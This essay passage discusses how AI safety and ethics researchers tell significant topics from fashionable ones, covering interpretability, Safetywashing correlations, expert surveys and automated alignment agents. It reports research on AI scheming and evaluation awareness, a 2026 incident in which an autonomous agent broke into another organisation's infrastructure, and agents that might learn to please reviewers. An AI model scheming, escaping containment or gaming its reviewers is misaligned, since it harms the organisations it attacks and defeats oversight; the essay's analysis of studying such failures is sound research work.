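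Wentworth thinks people overvalue experimental work that quickly produces something to show, while this argument is that they overvalue abstract work that may never produce anything testable. Both complaints could be right if the approval comes from different people. Forum readers may admire a brilliant theoretical essay while funders pay for benchmarks, so a young researcher could win praise for the essay and a salary for the benchmark. But a problem isn't necessarily important because it is hard or dull.

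### When colleagues don't object

Researchers who talk constantly about impact may still approve of the wrong work. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that people in alignment accepted weak arguments for work that mainly made AI more capable. For example, some safety-minded researchers joined WebGPT, a direct predecessor of ChatGPT that let a language model search the internet, partly on the grounds that a model able to look things up would be more honest.

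Another argument was that rapid progress now would use up the easy gains and so prevent a more dangerous jump later. According to the essay, people applied this argument to whichever part of AI development they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would limit the overall pace. People can easily invent a future in which almost any project is beneficial, so they can cite impact to excuse a decision they have already made for money, prestige or a sense of importance.

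Colleagues could have challenged these justifications, but the essay describes a strong reluctance to criticise powerful people in the field. Its author admits to downvoting a post on this subject, probably for fear that the community would alienate OpenAI.

This is one insider's account, written with hindsight, and some people involved disagree. Paul Christiano, who worked on training models with human feedback, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if its developers had trained it only on good examples of dialogue. *What just happened?* finds this implausible but doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Even so, the example shows why approval from people who share one's goals is weak evidence of impact, especially if they are uncomfortable disagreeing.

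### The rise of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a good test of whether researchers follow fashion or evidence, because it grew quickly and one of its leaders then publicly lowered his expectations. Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says it grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called it probably the most broadly respected direction in the field.

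Some of the field's growth had little to do with results. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who both study language models, wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some academics in language processing into the field. Transformer quotes their summary: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Once enough students want a topic, academics who offer it can recruit more easily, and each new adviser makes it a safer choice for the next student. Other language researchers complain that the newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods.

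The joke about pizza doesn't measure why people joined, and a topic can be worthwhile even if people join for poor reasons. The same caution applies to Dan Hendrycks's claim that the surge reflected the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes its move in 2025 away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out in detail how a network produces its behaviour. The team now prefers projects that it can check on a proxy task for some safety goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the model's instructions or reading its chain of thought, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, but they then check their findings on a proxy task.

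Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave some of the reasons in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can change this awareness by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity. In Anthropic's work, simple steering did better than more complex methods. If a simpler method does a job better than a more complex one, the complex one needs some other justification, such as finding faults that the simpler method misses.

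This looks more like a response to evidence than a change of fashion. The team named a specific comparison whose result went against its earlier approach. *Neel Nanda*, a profile on the MATS website, dates Nanda's growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024, well before the announcement. He had also trained about 50 people through MATS, so he had a reputation to lose. Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

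However, one team's disappointment doesn't prove that nobody can succeed, and Nanda's reasons may not be everyone else's. A student who joined because Nanda was enthusiastic and leaves because Nanda has changed his mind is following him both times. To tell whether researchers are responding to results or to prominent statements, someone could compare when each appeared with when researchers changed topic. It would be a good sign if people also dropped the newer, simpler methods when those failed. The best evidence for the ambitious approach would be a dangerous fault found by detailed reverse-engineering after every simpler method had missed it.

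The two complaints about peer approval would lead to different judgements of the team's decision. Someone worried about impractical theory should welcome proxy tasks, but Wentworth might see them as more streetlighting, because they favour questions that researchers can already test on today's models. In the comments on his post, he was more favourable to interpretability than to most other work in the field. He thought it could plausibly deal with the core problems of alignment, but only if researchers had about ten times as long as they seem to have.

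### Similar complaints about AI ethics

Thilo Hagendorff's *Blind spots in AI ethics* (2022) contains the closest counterpart to the streetlighting argument. He argued that AI ethics sticks to a few principles, mainly explainability, fairness and privacy, which engineers can turn into something measurable. He thought this reduces complicated social ideas to what a computer can calculate. The subjects he considered neglected included data labelers in insecure jobs, AI's effect on the environment and the interests of animals.

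*Whose Safety?* found far more papers on privacy and fairness than on labour or the environment, which fits part of his description. Ethicists who write about workers may prefer journals that the study didn't cover, so the real gap could be smaller.

But there is a good case for working on measurable topics. If a city's housing software rejects 30% of eligible black applicants and 10% of eligible white ones, a journalist can report the figures and a court can order the city to fix the software. A richer account of injustice may explain why the difference exists, but it is harder for a court to act on. Measurement does the most harm when nobody looks beyond the figures. For instance, the city could equalise the two rates by rejecting more white applicants, and researchers could record this as an improvement.

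Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2023) criticises the ethical principles that companies and governments publish as too vague. Munn calls them meaningless because people dispute what they require, isolated because industry and education largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. He also thinks they divert money and people from more effective work. Roytburg and Miller cite him for the related concern that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague to guide someone building a system.

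The word "useless" may be too strong. A benefit claimant could hold an agency to its published promise of human review before any law required it, and a legislature might later turn that promise into a right. Researchers could measure how much principles achieve by comparing organisations that adopted them with similar ones that didn't, and looking at how their software affected people. Without such a comparison, critics and defenders of principles are both relying on examples.

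In *To Each Technology Its Own Ethics*, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2022) object to founding new branches of ethics, such as robot ethics, data ethics and AI ethics, for every technology. They argue that more general branches often cover the new cases already. Peer approval could encourage new branches, because someone who names a field may be cited by everyone who enters it. An old argument about consent can also look original to readers in the new field who have never seen the earlier version.

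But a new branch can also help people with a shared problem find one another. A general ethicist may not know enough about companion chatbots to notice that a software update can abruptly change the "personality" of one that a lonely person depends on. A specialist is more likely to notice, and can still use older work on dependence and consent. Researchers who start a new branch should therefore be able to name a problem or solution that the general discussion had missed.

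### How separate audiences keep separate standards

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety also have arguments for ignoring each other's priorities. Some ethics researchers say that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people AI is already harming. Some engineers say that AI ethics recommendations are too broad to put into practice. Roytburg and Miller call these the distraction argument and the scoping argument. Both are about priorities, so better experiments in either field won't settle them.

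The two researchers started with 102,329 conference papers and kept 6,442 on ethics or safety, by 20,690 authors. Their 83% figure for ties within the same field covers only authors with at least two of these papers. Among safety authors, 73.5% of the relevant ties were with other safety authors, and among ethics authors, 68.2% were with other ethics authors. At these rates, there are about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the fields, so 83% of the total are within a field. Since ties within and between these two groups are enough to produce the 83% figure, it seems to leave out authors whose papers used keywords from both fields, who make up 51% of the authors in the network.

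The remaining authors are still much more separated than they would be by chance. If the 1,233 purely safety authors and 1,003 purely ethics authors had chosen collaborators at random, only about 51% of the ties would have been within one field. But many researchers belong to neither group. They count as mixed if they used even one keyword from the other field, so the number of mixed researchers may exaggerate how many really work in both.

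Roytburg and Miller also report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, and conclude that contact depends on a small elite. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random. Most of the concentration comes from a few authors having very many co-authors, which would happen without any division between ethics and safety. Better evidence of a division is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels. That difference suggests a modest barrier, and researchers can still read work by people they have never written with.

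Separate audiences can hold different standards even if everyone is fair. An ethics referee might ask the student with the fraud study which claimants lost money and whether they could appeal. A safety referee might ask whether the findings would apply to more capable systems. Both questions are sensible, but a researcher who hears only one of them for ten years will come to see it as the test of a serious project. Researchers who find that question misguided will probably publish elsewhere, so they won't be there to challenge it.

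Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with referees from both fields. The effect would depend on how the referees combine their votes. Suppose each side has an independent 40% chance of approving an interdisciplinary paper. If both must approve, the paper has a 16% chance of acceptance, and the joint track will discourage the work it was meant to support. If one side's approval is enough, the chance is 64%, but the track will also accept more papers that the other side considers poor.

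Some safety researchers hardly use conferences at all. David Krueger, the Montreal professor quoted earlier, said in 2023 that one reason they usually give is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, according to Transformer. Many discuss their work on LessWrong, a public forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, even professional alignment researchers need significant trust from existing members, which they can earn by posting good work on LessWrong. This probably keeps discussion well informed, but it also lets people who already share certain standards decide who else has met them.

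Isolation sometimes helps, as it may have helped the Soviet physicists who worked on gauge fields, and Wentworth wants his recruits to have a separate community for a similar reason. But isolation protects bad ideas from criticism as much as good ones, so an isolated group needs some outside test of its results.

### Scheming and the apes

Research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, has drawn criticism for lacking such a test. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares it with research on ape language. In the 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees, and some thought the animals could form sentences. One team raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and at first believed he could. When the team's leader, Herbert Terrace, reviewed the video recordings, he found that Nim was often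 repeating signs his teachers had just made.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar risks in research on scheming: attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes and lacking a clear theory. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they also expressed concern that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. People who are sincerely worried about rogue AI may see it in ambiguous behaviour, and colleagues who share the worry may not look hard for a more ordinary explanation.

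A shared belief doesn't make a finding false, and people outside the community have biases too, including companies that don't want to hear that their product deceives people. AI systems are also much easier to study than apes. A team can run the same test 1,000 times, change one sentence in the instructions and run it again, or give the model to a sceptic. The topic also doesn't appear overcrowded, at least at the conferences that *Whose Safety?* covers.

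This is consistent with the main recommendation of *Lessons from a Chimp*, which is to study scheming more rigorously, because a topic can deserve more attention even if some of its best-known results get too much. Transformer quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who wrote in Vox that the researchers want more careful claims because they take the risks seriously.

One remedy is to have people judge a model's behaviour without knowing which results would support their theory. Suppose a team collects 200 transcripts, half from a situation in which the model would gain by deceiving its developers and half from one in which it would not. Raters who don't know which is which mark each transcript for signs of scheming. If they find it in 30 of the transcripts where the model would gain and 28 of the others, the model's apparent motive has made almost no difference, and the team should suspect its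 raters or its definition. If they find it in 30 and 2, a colleague who thinks the whole subject is a fashion would have to explain the difference.

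## How can a researcher tell a significant topic from a fashionable one?

A topic can be significant and fashionable at once, so a researcher can't identify one kind by ruling out the other. Several questions can help a researcher decide before committing years to a project, though each is misleading in some cases.

### Hamming's question

In *You And Your Research*, Hamming (1986) recalled how he started eating lunch with a table of chemists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where he was a mathematician. He first asked them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later, he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important. They stopped welcoming him after that.

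Hamming called a problem important only if researchers had a "reasonable attack" on it, a way of starting that might succeed. Time travel and antigravity would be worth any amount of money, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody had such an attack. He thought most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea suggests an attack on one of them.

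An AI researcher could write such a list and note what is missing for each problem. For example, a researcher who wants to know how often fraud-detection software wrongly stops people's benefits may be unable to start while agencies keep their records secret. If a court orders an agency to release them, the researcher can start promptly. The list also gives some protection against fashion, because the researcher wrote it before the latest topic became popular.

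Hamming's evidence that the question helps is thin. One of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him months later that thinking about it all summer had been worthwhile. McCall went on to head his department and join the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again. But McCall said he hadn't changed his research, so the question can't have helped him by leading him to a better topic. Promotion and membership of an academy are also signs of status. Hamming mostly studied famous scientists, and his standard of importance included a guaranteed Nobel Prize. A researcher who adopted that standard might ignore a useful problem that no prize committee would notice.

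The question can also make people dismiss small problems that could grow into important ones. Hamming said that after Walter Brattain shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, Brattain could work only on great problems, and that fame had a similar effect on Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. The demand for a workable attack can also become an excuse for choosing problems because they are easy to study. Researchers can reduce that risk by keeping a hard problem on their list even when they have no way to work on it this year.

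### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Hamming's question leaves out how many people are already working on a problem. Effective altruists often compare problems instead by their importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much progress to expect from extra effort), and neglectedness (how little effort the problem receives compared with how much would be useful).

A simple assumption turns these into a formula. Suppose progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people at work, n, so that every doubling of the workforce brings the same amount of progress. This could happen if the first people to arrive solve the easiest parts. If V is the problem's importance and a its tractability, the total value of the work is

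V·a·ln n

and one more researcher adds

V·a·ln((n + 1)/n) ≈ V·a/n

The approximation is good unless n is very small. With 20 people already at work, it overstates the next person's contribution by about 2.5%. Other assumptions about returns give other formulas. In Kitcher's model of the chemists, an extra person's contribution falls even faster as more people take up a method.

Suppose that, for the doctoral student choosing between the flattery benchmark and the fraud study, flattery is five times as important because so many people use chatbots, but 500 people already work on it, compared with 20 on the harm done by fraud-detection software. If V is 100 for flattery and 20 for fraud detection, and a is 1 for both, the student would add 0.2 by building the benchmark and 1.0 by doing the fraud study.

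| Assumptions | Benchmark | Fraud study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Fraud study has a tenth of the tractability (a = 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Only 50 people work on flattery | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The second row could describe an agency that refuses to release its records, leaving the student little to study. The answer changes when the fraud study's tractability falls below a fifth of the benchmark's, so the student only has to judge whether it is above or below that level.

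The third row shows an easy mistake. Perhaps 500 people study flattery, but the student counts only the 50 who build tests for it. If tests are one of ten equally important parts of the problem, V should also fall from 100 to 10, which brings the value of the benchmark back to 0.2. Any topic looks neglected if a researcher defines it narrowly enough, and grant applicants have a reason to do so.

The formula fails when a topic needs a critical mass. Suppose ten people must help build a data set before anyone can learn anything from it, and only three have started. With V at 20 and a at 1, the formula gives a fourth person a value of 6.7, although that person will achieve nothing unless six more follow. The tenth person gets a value of only 2.2, despite making everyone else's work useful. If nobody has started, n is zero and the formula gives an infinite value, which is absurd. Some topics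 are empty because nobody has thought of them and others because they are hopeless, so it helps to find people who tried the topic and left, and ask them why.

The formula also leaves out differences in skill between researchers. The student could do either project equally well, but someone who is six times as good at building benchmarks as at interviewing claimants should build benchmarks, even on the starting estimates. Social approval can lead researchers to overlook their own strengths by making them feel that they ought to have the skills the newest topic requires.

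### Four questions about fashion

A researcher's estimate of V may reflect fashion, since people tend to overrate whatever their colleagues are discussing. Answers to more concrete questions are less subject to this bias.

One test is to ask who would act on the result. A good answer names a person or organisation and a decision, such as the official who will decide next spring whether an agency keeps its fraud-detection software. The researcher can then ask that official what finding would change the decision. If no finding would, the project may still add to knowledge, but its claim to practical impact is weak. This test is often unfair to basic research. For example, the Soviet physicists who kept working on gauge fields probably could not have named anyone waiting for their results.

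Another test is whether a negative finding would still be worth reporting. If the fraud study found that the software rarely made mistakes and that appeals corrected most of them, the agency and claimants would both learn something. If the flattery benchmark found no flattery, the student would probably make the questions harder until it did. Writing down the plan in advance makes it more difficult to adjust a study this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) required each AI agent to describe its method in a short paper before training a model. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't change its reasoning to fit the result. But some valuable work fails this test. One working attack on a hospital's software is important even if 50 failed attempts would have taught nobody much.

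A researcher can also ask whether the result will matter after the current models are replaced. Hamming resolved never again to solve an isolated problem except as an example of a class. A measurement of how often one chatbot flatters its users will be out of date after the next release, but a reliable way to distinguish flattery from justified agreement could be useful for years. However, this test undervalues urgent work. A warning about a dangerous product is no longer needed once the company withdraws the product, but the withdrawal may be what the researcher wanted.

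A researcher can ask whether they would still want the result to exist, and to become well known, if someone else got the credit. This is a better test than asking whether they would do the work if nobody ever saw it, which is very hard to answer honestly. Someone who enjoys a useless puzzle might happily solve it in secret, and a researcher can reasonably refuse to do work that nobody will see, because such work seldom changes anything. Hamming found it distasteful that scientists have to sell their work, but he insisted that they do it. He described colleagues who kept quiet in meetings and then filed a report three weeks later, when the decision had already been made.

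### Is it safety or just capability?

Safety researchers also have reason to doubt a popular topic if the problem shrinks whenever developers make models more capable, because work on it may then be ordinary AI development with a more attractive label. This relabelling is called safetywashing, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace arguments about it with measurements.

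They first gave each of 26 chat models a score for general capability. They rescaled the models' results on 12 tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, so that each test had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and tests with a wider spread of results wouldn't dominate. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B, a fairly large model, scored 4.85, while a very small version of Qwen-1.5 scored −7.56.

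Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed rankings give −100%. If only the top two of five models swap places, the correlation is 90%. They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

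In the table, a higher benchmark result always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means the more capable models tended to behave less safely.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
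| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not filling gaps in a story with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

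The more capable models knew more about ethics but flattered users more. This favours the student's benchmark, because it suggests flattery doesn't disappear as models improve. But small differences between tests can matter a lot. BBQ also has questions whose answers are in the text, and on these the correlation was 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on those questions as evidence of safety.

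They found a similar problem with measuring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, would be 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. The first model looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. In the study, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

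A property can improve with capability and still need work. Suppose better models reduce the rate of dangerous medical advice from 10% to 1%, while use rises from 1 million conversations to 100 million. The number of dangerous answers would rise from 100,000 to 1 million. A high correlation with capability also describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that a particular safety method fails. A researcher could train one model in two ways and compare the results, which would hold general capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may be useful for this kind of comparison.

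Ren and colleagues' verdict on scalable oversight is also too harsh. Researchers use GPQA and QuALITY in oversight experiments because the questions are hard for people to check. A more capable model will answer more of them correctly, but the experiments are meant to find out whether a person can get the truth from a model that knows more. We can't tell that from the correlation in the table. Their claim that a higher score on these questions is not, by itself, progress in oversight is better supported.

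A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as they point out. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero. The estimates are also imprecise because they cover only 26 models. The 33.2% for Discrim-Eval is compatible with a true figure from about −10% to 65%, even if we treat models from the same developer as independent. The figure for flattery is more secure, but it is based on 2024 models. A researcher who wants to rely on it should repeat the calculation with current models, which requires only those models' benchmark results.

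### Do experts agree on priorities?

A researcher who doubts their own estimates can look at other people's. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports specialists' ratings of 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the results.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

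Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25. Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, and tests for deception and related behaviour third. Theoretical work on how neural networks learn came last.

The order of the top-ranked areas means little. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and each ranked area received between 3 and 16 ratings for each statement. Just three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead, the area would have fallen to sixth place.

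The respondents were also judging mostly their own subjects, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited people who had written papers in each area and asked them to rate only areas they knew. The ranking therefore compares different groups' enthusiasm, and it isn't surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. Multiplying the averages also hides differences that matter to a researcher. Securing access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, while better ways of learning what people want from AI scored 3.60 and 3.67. Their promise scores are almost identical, at 13.1 and 13.2, but the first suits someone willing to take on a hard problem and the second suits someone who wants steadier progress.

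The survey is more useful for finding out where experts disagree. Sixteen people rated work on detecting hidden abilities in models, and nearly all thought it important and tractable. Some of this agreement is automatic, because an average close to 5 leaves little room for variation. But opinions were very divided on analysing a network's features and circuits, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, with a standard deviation for importance of about 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents agreed much more about testing and applying interpretability methods, which ranked 13th. The answers predate the Google DeepMind interpretability team's announcement that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, so a newcomer could already have seen that the most admired part of the field was among its most disputed.

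The survey provides almost no guidance for AI ethics. O'Brien and colleagues dropped all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy because too few people had rated them. They had also left out governance and social research from the start. The student's fraud study wouldn't appear in such a survey, and a threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion would exclude many harms to benefit claimants.

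A memo from the Federation of American Scientists refers to "substantial expert consensus" about research on AI reliability and security, but the survey's 53 respondents are too few to support that claim. One pattern in the survey has since appeared elsewhere, though. Six of the nine areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability concerned security. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which presents a 2026 paper by the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others, similarly reports that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. The most cost-effective priorities were shared foundations, such as common procedures for assessing systems and responding to incidents. Building these brings little recognition, which may be why the field lacks them.

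### When popularity is good evidence

Agreement that a topic matters is stronger evidence when people formed their opinions separately. Suppose a researcher thinks a topic is as likely to matter as not, and asks ten colleagues, each of whom is right about such questions 70% of the time. If all ten say it matters and judged independently, the chance that it does is over 99.9%. If nine copied the first, the chance is only 70%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about research findings. Ten papers may each suggest that an AI system isn't scheming, but if they all assume the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

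A topic's popularity is also good evidence of its significance when an event has justified the interest. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into another organisation's infrastructure, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Researchers who took up the containment of AI agents after that had a reason beyond fashion, because the incident showed that a failure many people considered speculative could happen outside a laboratory.

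In this case, there were earlier signs that the topic mattered. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which closed more than a year before the breach, oversight and monitoring of AI agents ranked fourth and control ranked 15th. Yet Delaney and colleagues had found no papers on control in their sample of company research up to July 2024. A researcher who combined these findings could have chosen the topic before it was popular.

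IST surveyed national security specialists about AI from 30 April to 15 July 2026, ending just before the breach became public. A speaker in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* was sure that the incidents of that summer would have influenced the answers. Surveying the same people again would show how their answers changed. If they became more worried about containing AI agents but not about unrelated risks, they would be responding to what the incident revealed. If they became more worried about everything, the news had probably just changed their mood.

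Even a justified rush into a topic can make it a worse choice for the next researcher. Suppose an incident shows that a problem is three times as important as people thought, raising V from 50 to 150, and the number of people working on it then rises from 25 to 250. By the formula above, an extra researcher was worth 2.0 before the incident and is worth 0.6 afterwards. A newcomer might therefore do more good by looking for a related failure that hasn't made the news.

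### What automated researchers leave to people

The number of people working on a topic is becoming a less reliable guide to how crowded it is, because AI agents can now do some of the research. Chen and two colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three work at Anthropic, which makes the model. They had these agents try to reduce ten known failures of language models, including flattery, deception and giving in to harmful requests.

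Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the training had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so neglecting any one benchmark lowered the score sharply. Closing 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%, while closing 50% and 0% would score zero.

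For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues recognise. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, while the agents could keep the best of about 150 scored attempts. There were about four human ideas per failure. If only luck separated the scores, the best of 150 would beat the best of four about 97% of the time. But agents could change which work is worth a person's time even without being better than people. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that train the models,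 while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Suppose agents soon do as much work on well-measured flattery as 4,500 people. The effective number of people working on it would rise from 500 to 5,000, and the value of one more person doing the same kind of work would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. Human ideas didn't seem to help the agents much. When Chen and colleagues gave them a researcher's idea as a starting point in 30 runs, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own ideas.

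However, the agents could work only on failures that somebody had already learned to measure, and a new or rare failure has no benchmark. Failures that appear only after an AI system has worked for days would also be slow and expensive to study this way. When the agents had only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to other tests, so people still need to devise varied benchmarks. A researcher who finds a new kind of failure and works out how to measure it may therefore be more valuable than before, while one who offers a slightly better fix for a familiar failure is probably less valuable.

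The agents also tend to choose similar methods. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own unflattering answers, an approach close to one already prominent in the literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel, the resulting method did much better against power-seeking but worse against flattery in simulated conversations. A person who tries something outside the main literature will probably be doing what the agents seldom do, but that alone is no reason to expect it to work.

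Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, are concerned about tasks that have no clear measure of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding whether a test of honesty shows that a model is honest. They also include choosing research directions among these tasks. If developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. An agent trained this way to propose topics might just learn to propose whatever is fashionable among its reviewers, whether or not it is significant.

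This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it doesn't imply that people choose topics well. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" despite the lack of evidence. Physicists could correct that mistake after later experiments exposed it. But a mistaken belief that an advanced AI system is safe might cause a catastrophe before anyone could correct it, so people may have to keep making these judgements even though they know they aren't very good at them.

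### The student's choice

All this gives the doctoral student more reason to choose the fraud study. An AI agent may soon be able to improve a model's score on a flattery benchmark overnight, but it can't yet win the trust of people who have lost their benefits or negotiate with a reluctant agency. Whether the study is possible depends mainly on the agency, so the student should ask it for access before choosing.

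Finding out about access takes little time. Suppose it uses one month of a two-year project. If there is only a 10% chance that the agency agrees, asking first has an expected value of (0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2) × 23/24, or about 0.27, compared with 0.2 for starting the benchmark immediately. With these estimates, asking is worthwhile if the chance of agreement is above about 1%.

The student should also ask the agency and the national auditor what they are planning. If the agency is about to replace the software, the study will matter less, but even if its importance fell from 20 to 5, it would still be ahead, at 0.25. If the agency refuses access, the student might reach claimants through advice charities or court records instead. That would still be the better choice if it allowed more than a fifth of the progress that access would allow.

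If none of these routes works, the student should build the benchmark, but for a kind of flattery that existing tests miss. It could, for example, test whether chatbots agree with claimants who wrongly believe they have no right to appeal. Advice charities could use the results to decide which chatbots to warn people about, and developers could use them to fix the failure.

The student may also need a publication to get a job. Spending four months on a small version of the benchmark first would take a sixth of the time available for the fraud study. That could be worthwhile if it improves the student's chance of staying in research, provided the benchmark doesn't end up taking the full two years.
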